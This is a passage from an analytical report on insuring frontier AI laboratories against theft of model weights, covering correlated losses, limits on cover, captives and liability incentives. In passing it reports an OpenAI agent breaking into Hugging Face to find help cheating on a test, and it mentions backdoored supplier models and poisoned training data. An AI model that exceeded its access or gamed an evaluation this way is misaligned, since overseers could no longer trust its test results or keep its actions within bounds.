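In the premium calculated for one laboratory, the return on investors' capital cost more than the expected loss. An insurer normally reduces that cost by selling many similar policies, so that good luck with some customers offsets bad luck with others. This works only if the losses are largely independent. Insurers call the build-up of losses across many policies from one cause "accumulation". *Cyber insurance unpacked* (Currat, Perry and Yong, 2026), a study by staff of the Bank for International Settlements and the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, describes such correlated events, rather than average ransomware attacks, as the core challenge for cyber insurers.

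Many losses could arrive at once in two ways. First, a weakness in something several developers share could expose all of them, and insurers would pay under several of their policies in the same year. Second, a stolen or compromised model could harm thousands of other firms. Insurers would then pay under those firms' policies, even if they never insured the developer.

### One weakness, several developers

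Frontier developers rely on many of the same suppliers. The supply chain runs from the machines that make advanced chips, through the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and Nvidia's processors, to a few large cloud providers, according to *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a 2026 report by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum from CyberCube, a company that models cyber losses for insurers. Currat and colleagues report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google account for over 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure, and that each had a significant outage in 2025.

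When a cloud service stops, however, a laboratory loses income but its weights are not stolen. To steal weights from several laboratories at once, an attacker would need a flaw that gives access to stored files or processors at each of them, and would have to use it before anyone repaired it. Laux and colleagues include the compromise of processors among their scenarios. But in their only real example of a failure in the AI supply chain, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model three days after its release in June 2026. All the model's users lost access at the same time without any attack on it.

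The evidence is somewhat stronger for shared software. Trout and colleagues report that researchers have found a family of attacks on the tools programmers use to build AI systems. They also describe poisoned data that could compromise training at every developer, though researchers have only demonstrated such universal attacks and none has caused a major loss. Break-ins at shared suppliers do happen. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform where many AI companies share models and data, to look for information that would help it cheat on a test. An intruder with other aims might have altered files that several developers download, though this is conjecture. Such an attack would be more likely to lead to compromise than to theft, since developers don't keep their most valuable weights on a public platform.

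Laboratories could also suffer related losses because a state that wants a frontier model might attack every leading laboratory in the same year with the same method. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, which suggests that they have the capacity for such a campaign but is not evidence that any of them has planned one. However, a first theft could make others less likely, because the state would have less reason to steal a second model and the other laboratories would tighten their security.

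Court rulings could increase losses across many policies at once, even without a new attack. Trout and colleagues point out that a single appeal ruling can raise the expected claims of many otherwise unrelated policyholders, and that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s. If a court held one developer liable for what a thief did with its model, every other developer's liability insurer would immediately face a higher risk of claims.

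### Why selling more policies may not help

Suppose an insurer sells n policies. The yearly loss on each has the same variance, σ², and any two losses have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always occur together. The average loss per policy then varies from year to year as follows:

**Variance of the average loss = σ²[(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]**

This comes from adding the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ², and dividing by n². The first term shrinks as the insurer sells more policies, but the second term, ρσ², stays the same because it does not contain n.

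A policy with a 2% chance of paying $300 million in a given year has a standard deviation (σ) of $42 million. The table gives the standard deviation of the average loss per policy at three levels of correlation.

| Number of policies | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $42 million | $42 million | $42 million |
| 5 | $18.8 million | $20.6 million | $32.5 million |
| 100 | $4.2 million | $10.2 million | $29.8 million |
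| No limit | 0 | $9.4 million | $29.7 million |

If losses on any two policies have a correlation of 0.5, selling an unlimited number of policies spreads the risk no better than selling two independent ones. Even at a correlation of 0.05, the limit is equivalent to 20 independent policies. There are also so few frontier laboratories that an insurer could never sell 100 policies, so the part of the risk that shrinks with each added policy would remain large too.

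An insurer's capital has to cover its bad years, so the size of an unusually bad year matters more than how much losses typically vary. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a 1-in-200-year loss, an amount that a year's losses have at most a 0.5% chance of exceeding. Suppose one group of insurers sells the $300 million theft policy to each of five laboratories, and each laboratory has a 2% yearly chance of theft. The thefts could be independent, or a shared event with a 1% yearly chance could hit all five. In the shared case, each laboratory's separate risk is lowered to about 1.01% to keep its total at 2%.

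| | Independent thefts | With the shared event |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $30 million | $30 million |
| Chance of at least one claim in a year | 9.6% | 5.9% |
| Chance of two or more claims | 0.38% | 1.1% |
| Chance of five claims | About 1 in 310 million | 1% |
| 1-in-200-year loss | $300 million | $1.5 billion |

When the thefts are independent, the chance of two or more in a year is below 0.5%, so the 1-in-200-year loss is a single claim. The shared event raises the chance of five claims at once to 1% a year, twice that threshold. The expected loss doesn't change, but the insurers have more years without a claim, so their early results would look better than with independent thefts.

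The possibility of a shared event would raise the premium for each laboratory from $14 million to $38 million a year, assuming that insurers hold capital equal to the 1-in-200-year loss and investors still want a 10% return. The capital charge would rise from $6 million to $30 million, while expected losses would stay at $6 million and expenses at $2 million. The new premium is above the highest rate that Trout heard from insurers. This estimate overstates the increase for a large insurer, which can use the same capital to back its hurricane and fire policies. It also depends heavily on the assumed 1% chance of the shared event. If the chance were 0.4%, the 1-in-200-year loss would be $600 million, and insurers have no record from which to judge which figure is closer.

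### One stolen model, thousands of victims

The second route requires someone to steal a model that is good at breaking into computers and use it against many firms before they can protect themselves. Those firms would also have to hold insurance that covers their losses. If 5,000 of them each claimed $2 million, insurers would owe $10 billion, or about 33 times the hypothetical laboratory's entire $300 million coverage tower. An insurer that pays a victim can usually sue whoever was responsible, but it would compete with thousands of other claimants for that $300 million.

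An insurer is exposed to this loss even if it refuses to cover the laboratory, because the claims would come from its ordinary customers. It therefore has a financial interest in the laboratory's security.

The evidence gets weaker with each step. The one or two leaks that RAND counted are a precedent for theft, but no public case involves a model as capable as today's best. Anthropic's Mythos has the hacking ability that a thief would want, and Trout and colleagues report that this ability works without human help against every major operating system and browser.

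Laux and colleagues offer two partial examples of attacks on many firms at once. In January and February 2026, a criminal used AI tools to break into more than 600 Fortinet security devices in at least 55 countries by guessing weak passwords rather than exploiting new flaws. In July, an AI agent carried out a ransomware attack from start to finish, encrypting a database and demanding payment in bitcoin. As they describe them, neither attack involved a stolen model. AI has already helped an unskilled attacker reach hundreds of targets, but an attack on thousands of firms using a stolen frontier model is still conjecture.

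### What insurers said about Mythos

CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) lists leaks of the model among the events that could force insurers to reprice cyber risk. The company modeled how much claims could worsen during a policy year, before insurers could change their prices. It estimated a 25% chance that the loss ratio would end the year 10 percentage points above plan, a 10% chance of 20 points, and a low-single-digit percentage chance of 30 points. Swiss Re's *Building a sustainable cyber market in the AI era* projects worldwide cyber premiums of $16.4 billion for 2026, so 30 points would mean about $4.9 billion of extra claims.

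CyberCube cites the ransomware surge as a precedent and says it raised American loss ratios by 30 points in 2019. Trout dates the rise a year later. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Does Project Glasswing Expose PC Industry’s Glass Jaw* puts annual insured cyber losses at $500 million in 2019 and between $4 billion and $6 billion in 2025. It adds that reports of unauthorized access to Mythos heightened insurers' concern. Anthropic can cut off such access, but it could not stop a thief from using stolen weights.

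Others in the industry disagreed about how much Mythos would change. *Anthropic’s Mythos a ‘real, current threat’ to the cyber market* (Intelligent Insurer, 2026) reports that the chief executive of Arch, an insurer and reinsurer, called it a "real, current threat" that could make losses faster, larger and more systemic, but would not necessarily make cyber insurance unviable. *Cyber insurers reassess AI exposure as Mythos shifts focus to policy coverage* (Garlick, 2026) quotes brokers who were more sceptical. Tom Dryden of McGill and Partners expected AI mainly to turn ordinary hackers into credible ones, and Sam Cheshire of Gallagher pointed out that defenders use AI too. Swiss Re finds that AI-related cyber claims have been limited so far.

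If many more criminals attack separate targets, as Dryden predicts, average claims will rise, but insurers can raise premiums to match. Accumulation requires the attacks to succeed at about the same time or through the same flaw. Insurance Journal's *The AI Boom* (2026), an opinion article, gives the best reason to expect that, because AI may find flaws faster than organizations can repair them, so an attacker could exploit the same flaw in many systems at almost the same time. Whether this happens depends on how quickly software companies use similar models to repair their products.

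The extra danger from a theft also depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. Anthropic re-released Fable 5, its public version of Mythos, with new safeguards on 1 July 2026, but thieves could run a stolen copy without them. Once criminals can freely download a model with similar abilities, however, the theft of Anthropic's model adds little to insurers' risk. The danger is therefore probably greatest during the months when only one or two laboratories have a model with those abilities.

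### When the compromised model is a supplier

Many businesses run their products on a model rented from a developer. An attacker who planted a backdoor in such a model could harm these customers without attacking each one separately. Trout and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supply over 80% of deployments. They illustrate how quickly a change spreads with a 2025 update that accidentally made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI reversed the update a week later. Nobody has publicly documented a malicious change on that scale.

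Each developer offers several families of models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build applications keep a backup from another developer. Both would limit the damage. But while backups help when a model stops working, they do little against a hidden backdoor, because a customer who doesn't notice a problem has no reason to switch.

Insurers also struggle to measure their exposure. Laux and colleagues explain that an external scan can show that a company uses Anthropic's Claude, but cannot easily show what the company uses it for. One customer may use it to draft emails and another to approve payments. Insurers can therefore use market shares to estimate how many policyholders might be affected, but can learn very little from them about how much each would lose.

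Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company, but not an AI provider's mistake that creates "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Leung and colleagues agree that this risk fails the usual tests of insurability. Every customer of the failed model could claim at the same time, and customers would not pay a premium large enough to cover the worst case. None of the products they studied covers losses that accumulate across the market in this way.

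Insurers who sell AI cover have responded by excluding large outages at model providers and keeping limits in the tens of millions of dollars, according to Trout and colleagues, who recommend excluding such losses for now. Jenny Soubra of Verisk Underwriting Solutions told Reuters that some insurers in the wider cyber market are discussing exclusions for events in which one model causes losses at many organizations, though AI exclusions are still unusual there. Leung and colleagues predict more exclusions and lower caps for these events. They would consider their argument refuted if a provider's failure caused widespread losses without seriously disrupting the insurance market.

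S&P Global's *Soft Market, Hard Reality* reports that some cyber insurers are widening cover for income lost when a customer's supplier suffers an incident, even as premium rates fall. Competition is thus leading these insurers to take on more accumulation risk at lower premium rates.

Insurers could still face claims after excluding model-provider failures. Customers who could no longer claim on their own policies would have more reason to sue the laboratory, and its tech E&O insurers might then have to pay. The exclusion also would not apply to attacks with a stolen model, because the victims might not use that model themselves. To avoid those claims, insurers would have to exclude AI-enabled attacks generally. George Grimshaw of the broker Clear Group told Garlick that insurers might do this, and that Lloyd's might require such an exclusion across its market, as it did for state-backed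 attacks. An insurer would then have to prove that the attacker had used AI, which could be as difficult as proving that a state was responsible.

### How bad could a systemic cyber event be?

The best-known estimate is from Lloyd's (2023), which worked with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies to model an attack on a major financial payments system that disrupts business around the world. They estimated a global economic loss of $3.5 trillion over five years, compared with cyber premiums of just over $9 billion in 2022.

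The $3.5 trillion is a weighted average of the losses from three versions of the attack, which range from $2.2 trillion to $16 trillion. It measures lost economic output, and insurers would pay only a small part of it. Lloyd's put the probabilities of the three versions at 3.32%, 0.50% and 0.12%. Multiplying each loss by its probability and adding the results gives an expected loss of $140 billion. Lloyd's describes the percentages as five-year probabilities but also labels the first two "1 in 30-year" and "1 in 200-year", which would make them yearly probabilities. If they are yearly, the risk per year is about five times as high.

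Estimates of insured losses are far smaller. Claims Journal's *Catastrophe Scenarios Highlight Need to Better Understand Cyber Risk* (2019) describes a study that used CyberCube's scenarios and put the 1-in-100-year loss at $14.6 billion and the 1-in-200-year loss at just over $16 billion. The researchers applied the scenarios to a hypothetical $2.6 billion portfolio of standard cyber policies, Carrier Management reported. In some scenarios, lost business income made up over 90% of the insured cost. The market has since grown several times larger, so these figures are out of date. Beazley, Gallagher Re and Munich Re's *Triple threat* (2024) offers a newer model of how malicious software could cause losses across the industry.

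In a 2026 scenario, Trout and colleagues argue that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage, the same amount as in the running example, could erase several trillion dollars of economic output if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. This is a worst case rather than a forecast, and it assumes the economy would react as badly as the industries that lost terrorism cover after September 2001. Insurers can't yet look up a figure for the theft of a frontier model, and Trout and colleagues urge modelling firms to start producing AI catastrophe scenarios with proper loss estimates.

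### Were past events smaller than feared?

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty software update that disabled computers around the world. Estimates of the insured loss ranged from $270 million (the low end of the insurer Coalition's estimate) to $1.5 billion (the high end of CyberCube's). CyberCube thought it might be the largest single loss in the 20-year history of cyber insurance, though still far below the extreme scenarios in its models. A year later, Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike’s outage, one year on* reported that industry sources called the financial effects negligible but the event a "close call".

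Sceptics can reasonably conclude that modellers exaggerate. Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) suggests why the loss stayed small. The outage affected less than 1% of companies with cyber insurance. CrowdStrike also produced a fix quickly, and many customers could restore their systems within their policies' waiting period, typically 4 to 12 hours.

Those reasons apply fairly well to a compromised model that simply fails. The developer can withdraw it or restore an earlier version, and many customers would recover within hours. They apply poorly to a theft, because a laboratory cannot recall stolen weights the way CrowdStrike could correct its own update, and victims would have to repair each flaw that the thief found. An attacker can also choose targets and strike again after the first repairs, whereas nobody was trying to make the CrowdStrike outage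 worse. Waiting periods reduce claims for lost income, but not claims for the cost of investigators, ransoms or stolen data. If five laboratories each had a policy that paid $300 million for any theft, and thieves used the same flaw against all of them, each would receive the full amount, however quickly the supplier repaired the flaw.

The historical record is also too short to show that the models are wrong, since a catastrophe with a 1% chance each year would probably not have happened in 20 years.

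Low insurance coverage has also limited insurers' losses. Hampden's *CrowdStrike and the insurance implications* cites an estimate by the insurance company Parametrix that the CrowdStrike outage caused $5.4 billion in economic losses. Parametrix put the insured part at $540 million to $1.08 billion, or 10% to 20%, for the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, according to Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says* (2024). For NotPetya, Hampden gives insured losses of just over $3 billion out of $10 billion. Currat and colleagues put the insured share of all cyber losses at only about 1%.

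Suppose the $100 billion of external harm in the running example took the form of cyberattacks on businesses.

| Share of the harm that is insured | Insurers pay | Compared with 2026 cyber premiums of $16.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, as for cyber losses in general | $1 billion | 6% |
| 10% to 20%, as for CrowdStrike | $10 billion to $20 billion | 61% to 122% |
| 30%, as for NotPetya | $30 billion | 183% |

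At the lowest share, insurers would have a bad quarter and victims would bear almost the whole loss. At the highest, claims from one stolen model would equal nearly two years of the world's cyber premiums. An attacker looking for money would probably choose large companies, which are the most likely to have insurance, so the 1% figure is probably too low for this kind of attack.

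## How much cover can a developer buy, and how does it compare with the possible harm?

Insurers sell each developer only a small amount of cover, partly because they fear correlated losses. In October 2025, Dey of Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. One of the newspaper's sources put the figure significantly lower, but all of them agreed that the cover fell far short of the multibillion-dollar claims the company might face. OpenAI had raised $60 billion from investors by then, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), so even $300 million was only 0.5% of that sum. Nobody has published the policy's wording, and cover for "emerging AI risks" might not include the theft of files.

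In the stock market prospectus it filed in October 2026, Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident might exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Anthropic also listed intellectual property theft among the risks its policies might not fully cover, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic*. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company named state-sponsored hackers and insiders as possible attackers, including people who take a job there under a false identity. Companies fill prospectuses with warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so these passages are weak evidence on their own. OpenAI's draft prospectus remains confidential, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock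 IPO*.

People who sell insurance describe the same shortage. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal (republished by Hindustan Times) that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of liability cover and could afford it, but that nobody sells it. Nick Studer of Marsh also complained of too little capacity, but said this was changing.

### The largest limits on sale

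Policies written specifically for AI liability have limits of $2 million to $50 million, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. Munich Re's policy, which covers errors by AI models, has a limit at the top of that range. Some of these products cover only a "declared and scheduled" model, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, so a laboratory would have to list an unreleased model before it was stolen.

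The size of the largest cyber towers is harder to find out. Companies rarely disclose their limits, partly because an extortionist could use the figure to set a ransom. Merck had $1.75 billion of property insurance at the time of the NotPetya attack, which gives some idea of how much cover a very large company can buy. But Merck bought that cover mainly for factories and stock, which insurers know how to value.

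Trout looked for the largest limits in any line of property or liability insurance. He found single policies in the low billions, for airlines and nuclear operators, and estimated that no company's combined cover exceeds $20 billion. He treats that figure as the most that commercial insurance can cover.

| Cover | Highest limit | What it covers | Share of a $100 billion harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist AI policy | $50 million | Mainly errors by AI models | 0.05% |
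| OpenAI's reported cover (2025) | $300 million, disputed | "Emerging AI risks" | 0.3% |
| Merck's property programme (2017) | $1.75 billion | Physical damage, including corrupted data | 1.75% |
| Largest programmes in any line | Under $20 billion | All of a company's large risks combined | Under 20% |

The hypothetical laboratory's $300 million tower therefore matches the higher reported figure for OpenAI's cover. A $20 billion programme would exceed the $16.4 billion in cyber premiums that Swiss Re expects worldwide in 2026. Headline limits can also overstate what a customer would receive after one event. Trout notes that policies often cap each claim well below their annual total.

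### Why one customer cannot draw on all of insurers' capital

American property and liability insurers have about $1.1 trillion of surplus, meaning assets beyond what they expect to owe. A $100 billion loss would use up about 9% of that surplus, yet a developer can't buy even $1 billion of AI cover.

Insurers have already committed that surplus to other customers. Trout roughly estimates that American insurers have promised $30 trillion to $45 trillion of cover, or about 27 to 41 times their surplus. They can do this because they never expect to pay every policy in full in the same year. They hold the surplus for years when a hurricane, a stock market fall and a series of lawsuits coincide, and regulators would not let them use all of it to back one laboratory's cover.

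Each insurer also limits what it can lose on a single customer, so the amount of cover available depends more on how many insurers will sell it than on the industry's total capital. Suppose an insurer has $10 billion of capital and will risk at most 1% of it, or $100 million, on any one company. For an unfamiliar risk, it might accept only a quarter of that, or $25 million. A developer would then need 12 such insurers to get $300 million of cover and 4,000 to get $100 billion.

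Even if enough insurers came forward, the policy would be too expensive. To promise $100 billion with certainty, they would have to hold about $100 billion in capital. If investors want an extra 10% a year on that capital, the charge is $10 billion a year, or 100 times the expected annual loss of $100 million. Even if insurers' other business let them hold only a tenth as much, they would need to charge $1 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the 12 months to September 2026 was $35 billion, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The $10 billion charge would be more than a quarter of that, which a company is unlikely to spend on a policy that would pay out, on average, once in a thousand years.

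### Self-insurance and captives

A developer that can't buy enough cover has to finance the remaining losses itself. Dey reports that Anthropic is paying for copyright settlements partly with its own money, after agreeing to pay authors $1.5 billion. OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' funds for the same purpose, and has discussed putting them in a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures.

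Captives are an ordinary part of corporate insurance. Naik (2026), in *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth*, counts more than 6,000 of them worldwide, with about $240 billion in yearly premiums. Oil and gas companies pioneered them five decades ago to cover oil spills and other hard-to-insure accidents. Michael Serricchio of Marsh expects AI data centres to bring explosive growth in captives, though he is talking mainly about cover for construction, property and liability, not stolen models.

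A captive suits losses that a company can predict fairly well. The company pays premiums to its captive rather than an outside insurer, and keeps the money and the investment income in years with few claims. The rating agency AM Best says the roughly 150 American captives it rates saved their owners more than $8 billion over five years. A captive can also cover the deductible on other policies, or provide cover that no outside insurer will sell. A laboratory could have its captive insure the lost value of its weights, which Chubb and Beazley exclude.

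However, the laboratory would be paying with its own money. If it puts $300 million into a captive and thieves take the weights, the captive pays its parent $300 million and is worth $300 million less. The group loses as much as it would have without the captive, and the only difference is that the laboratory has cash ready when it needs it.

A captive that builds its fund gradually may also have too little money when a theft happens. At $30 million a year, it would take ten years to accumulate $300 million, ignoring investment income. If the chance of theft is 2% a year, there is an 18% chance of at least one theft in that time. If a theft happened in the second year, the captive would have $60 million to pay out, and its parent would have to cover the rest of the loss.

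Risk leaves the group only if the captive buys reinsurance. The captive might keep the first $50 million of a loss and pay reinsurers to cover the next $250 million. Access to reinsurers is one reason to set up a captive, but reinsurers would have the same doubts about probability and accumulation as the insurers who refused to sell cover directly. The reinsured part is also the only part that gives an outsider a financial reason to inspect the laboratory's security, because the outsider would have to pay for a loss.

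A captive can still help victims. If its assets are legally separate, the developer's other creditors may be unable to take them in a bankruptcy. This protection is weaker if the developer can easily withdraw the money beforehand.

### The judgment-proof problem

Victims bear any losses that insurers and the developer cannot pay, so the developer has less reason to prevent those losses. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). For example, a company with $20 billion of assets that causes $100 billion of harm can pay for at most a fifth of it from those assets.

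In a simple version of the model, a company held liable for every harm it causes chooses its spending on precautions to minimize this yearly cost:

**Cost to the company = x + p(x) × min(A, H)**

A company spends x on precautions, which leaves a probability p(x) of a harm of size H. The total expected cost is x + p(x) × H. The company can lose no more than its assets, A, so when A is less than H, each reduction in p(x) is worth less to the company than to the public, and the company spends too little on precautions.

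Suppose the hypothetical laboratory has $20 billion of assets. Removing dangerous biological knowledge from its model would cost $30 million a year and halve the yearly chance of external harm from 0.1% to 0.05%. The public would save $50 million a year in expected harm, but the laboratory would avoid at most $10 million a year in expected liability, so it would not make the change if it considered only its own finances.

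A laboratory with too few assets to cover the possible harm also has less reason to buy insurance. If insurers offered this laboratory $100 billion of liability cover at the expected loss, without charging for expenses or capital, the premium would be $100 million a year. Without insurance, the laboratory's expected payment is only $20 million a year, because bankruptcy would end its obligations once its assets ran out. Four fifths of the premium would therefore protect victims rather than the laboratory's owners.

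The distortion is smaller under negligence law, which would govern most claims after a theft. A company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so it compares the cost of meeting the standard with its whole expected liability. Suppose meeting the standard costs $15 million a year. A laboratory with $20 billion would expect to pay $20 million a year in damages if it were careless, so it would meet the standard, even though it could pay only a fifth of the harm. A laboratory with $10 billion would expect to pay only $10 million a year, so it would not meet the standard. This assumes that victims can prove their case, which would be difficult after a theft.

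Theft also differs from pollution and many other accidents because the laboratory itself loses so much. Its expected loss is $101 million a year, more than the expected harm to outsiders. Even a laboratory with no fear of lawsuits would therefore have a strong reason to keep thieves out, but much less reason to limit what they could do with a stolen model.

The economist T. Randolph Beard identified an effect that could instead lead companies to take more care. When a company is heading for bankruptcy, some of the money it spends on precautions would otherwise go to victims, so the precautions cost its owners less. Trout, who summarizes this literature, agrees with Shavell that this effect matters little for very rare disasters. He also reports strong evidence from studies of environmental liability that companies with few assets take less care.

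### Can the largest developers pay?

In 2025, Trout asked which developers could survive a $20 billion liability. He was confident that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had net assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions. He thought the liability could easily bankrupt many of the start-ups, though Anthropic might survive if its investors kept backing it. He was unsure about OpenAI, but xAI seemed safer to him because of its supercomputer and Elon Musk's fortune.

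Those companies' finances have changed enormously since then.

| | Trout's 2025 figures | 2026 figures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Valued at about $60 billion | Valued at $965 billion, with $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments |
| OpenAI | Valued at $300 billion | Valued at $1.25 trillion, with cash undisclosed |
| xAI | Valued at $80 billion | Part of SpaceX, which set out to list at $1.8 trillion |

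Anthropic's cash and investments on 30 June 2026, as thezvi quotes them from the prospectus, were more than six times the liability in Trout's test. The Los Angeles Times' *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future* (2026) says OpenAI had raised over $185 billion by June 2026 but was not close to profitability, and would reportedly burn through more than $100 billion by 2029. OpenAI has no public balance sheet, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money it has raised is left.

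The case that the leading developers are judgment-proof is now considerably weaker for harm of $20 billion. Trout chose that figure because insurers might conceivably cover it, but the external harm in the running example is $100 billion. Anthropic could pay that from the cash and investments it held in June and have $31.7 billion left. The remainder would cover about ten months of payments under its computing agreement with SpaceX, which will come to $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. In total, Anthropic owes around $450 billion under cloud agreements lasting seven to ten years, according to thezvi, and it can't cancel most of them. If it went bankrupt, its cloud suppliers and bondholders would generally compete with the victims for whatever remained.

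A developer's high valuation would not fill the gap between its insurance cover and the possible harm. The valuation reflects the profits investors expect, and a catastrophe traced to the company's stolen model would reduce those profits. New investors would also know that much of their money would go to victims. OpenAI's recent fundraising shows that investor demand can change even in good times. SmartAsset reports that the company raised about $11 billion in early November 2026 and could take up to $20 billion, after an earlier reported goal of at least $30 billion.

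Anthropic's valuation matters more for incentives than for compensation. If a catastrophe destroyed the company, its owners would lose $965 billion, almost ten times the harm to outsiders in the example. The prospect of that loss would give them ample reason to prevent the catastrophe, even though the company could not turn its value into cash for victims. This supports Trout's objection that the standard model ignores future profits and everything else executives care about. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident.

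Trout therefore concludes that competition and overconfidence distort the industry's decisions more than a lack of assets does. This contradicts his earlier work and Weil's, which treat developers' inability to pay damages as the main distortion. Weil would have insurance pay only after a developer has used up its own assets, so that the developer keeps its incentive to be careful.

The disagreement depends largely on how large the harm is and whether anyone could trace it. Alphabet could survive a liability that would bankrupt a start-up. But if a thief secretly passes a model on and nobody identifies the model, even the richest developer pays nothing and its share price doesn't fall. Under almost any assumption, smaller laboratories with valuable models and little cash remain judgment-proof, meaning they couldn't pay the damages a court awarded against them.

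### What an insurer gains from better security

Insurers might correct some of these weak incentives by requiring precautions, but a policy limit caps an insurer's losses just as limited assets cap a company's. An insurer with a $300 million limit saves money if theft becomes less likely, but not if the external harm from a theft falls from $100 billion to $50 billion, because both amounts exceed the limit.

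The next table shows how four improvements would reduce each party's expected yearly loss. It assumes the ordinary policy wording from earlier calculations, no war exclusion, and courts that hold the laboratory fully liable. The middle column is for an uninsured laboratory with $20 billion of assets and ignores how much the theft itself would reduce those assets.

| Improvement | Fall in total expected loss | Laboratory's saving, uninsured | Insurers' saving |
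|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the chance of theft | $100.5 million | $60.5 million | $625,000 |
| Halve the response bill | $500,000 | $500,000 | $475,000 |
| Halve the chance of harm after a theft | $50 million | $10 million | $125,000 |
| Halve the harm, to $50 billion | $50 million | Nothing | Nothing |

Halving the chance of theft reduces the total expected loss about 200 times as much as halving the response bill, but it saves insurers only about a third more. They would therefore favour precautions that prevent ordinary break-ins, such as restricting which employees can reach the weights, and measures that make a break-in cheaper to handle. They might insist on a rehearsed response plan or a firm of investigators hired in advance at agreed rates. They would gain little if the developer removed dangerous knowledge before training or arranged to warn hospitals and software companies after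 a theft.

Detection doesn't always benefit insurers. An alarm that stops a thief before the files leave saves them money, but better records that reveal an old theft could cost them $50 million in response expenses for an incident nobody would otherwise have discovered. Outsiders would still benefit from the warning.

A strict war exclusion would narrow insurers' interests further. If insurers never pay for thefts by states, and can always prove state involvement, they gain nothing when a laboratory improves its defences against foreign intelligence services. They would want the laboratory to reach SL3, which should stop criminal gangs, but would have no financial reason to ask for SL4 or SL5.

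The sums in the last column are also small compared with the likely cost of serious security. Preventing every theft would save the insurers $1.25 million a year in expected claims, which is too little to fund a discount that would pay for an isolated data centre. They could offer a larger discount on a policy that paid $300 million for any theft, since its premium might be $18 million a year. But even a full refund of that premium could pay for only modest security improvements at a company of this size.

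Higher limits would partly improve insurers' incentives. With a $20 billion limit, insurers would expect to pay about $21 million a year, and halving the chance of harm after a theft would save them about $10 million of that. This would give them a reason to care about what a thief could do with the model. But they would save nothing if the harm fell from $100 billion to $50 billion, because both amounts exceed the limit.

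Not every theft would lead to harm on that scale. Suppose a thief used the model for fraud, and the laboratory acted quickly enough to cut its liability from $400 million to $100 million. Insurers with $250 million of their limit left would then pay $100 million instead of $250 million. A small limit therefore gives insurers a reason to reduce moderate harms, but leaves them indifferent to how far the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the limit.

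## Have insurers measured safety well in cyber and nuclear insurance?

An insurer that would save money if a laboratory improved its security still has to find out whether the laboratory has done so. Cyber insurance is one test of how well insurers judge their customers, and it is the closest in subject to weight theft because it covers break-ins. Nuclear insurance is closer in structure because a few companies run plants that could cause a catastrophe. Insurers seem to have learned much more about individual nuclear plants than about individual companies' computer security, though the best-known evidence of their success is weaker than it first appears.

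### Can insurers act as private regulators?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in 2012 that insurers often do a regulator's work. To set a price, an insurer has to estimate how likely a loss is and how large it would be, and those estimates also show which precautions are worthwhile. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a short version of the argument, calls lower premiums for careful customers the insurer's most basic tool. Insurers use application forms to find out who is careful, then check the answers with site inspections or, in life insurance, health tests. Drawing on the same literature, Trout adds that insurers have enforced private safety codes, paid for safety research, and lobbied governments to require new technology such as the airbag.

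*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) applies the argument to frontier AI. Weil objects to proposals that would let developers choose their own safety auditors, who collect a fee even if they approve an unsafe laboratory. He prefers compulsory liability insurance because an insurer that makes the same mistake may have to pay a claim from its own capital.

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied to the general argument in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). As Trout summarizes the sceptics' examples, insurers have failed to control moral hazard, failed to coordinate with one another, and charged too little to win customers. Some have encouraged customers to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. An insurer makes money when premiums exceed claims, which it can often achieve by raising prices or adding exclusions without making anyone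 safer.

Both sides accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm, but they disagree about how often it does and whether the gain outweighs the carelessness that insurance encourages. The answer depends partly on whether insurers can tell safe customers from unsafe ones, which is a different skill from setting the right average price. Cyber insurers' loss ratios have been on target in most years, but Trout accepts that this is little evidence of how accurately they price each customer.

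### What cyber insurers look at

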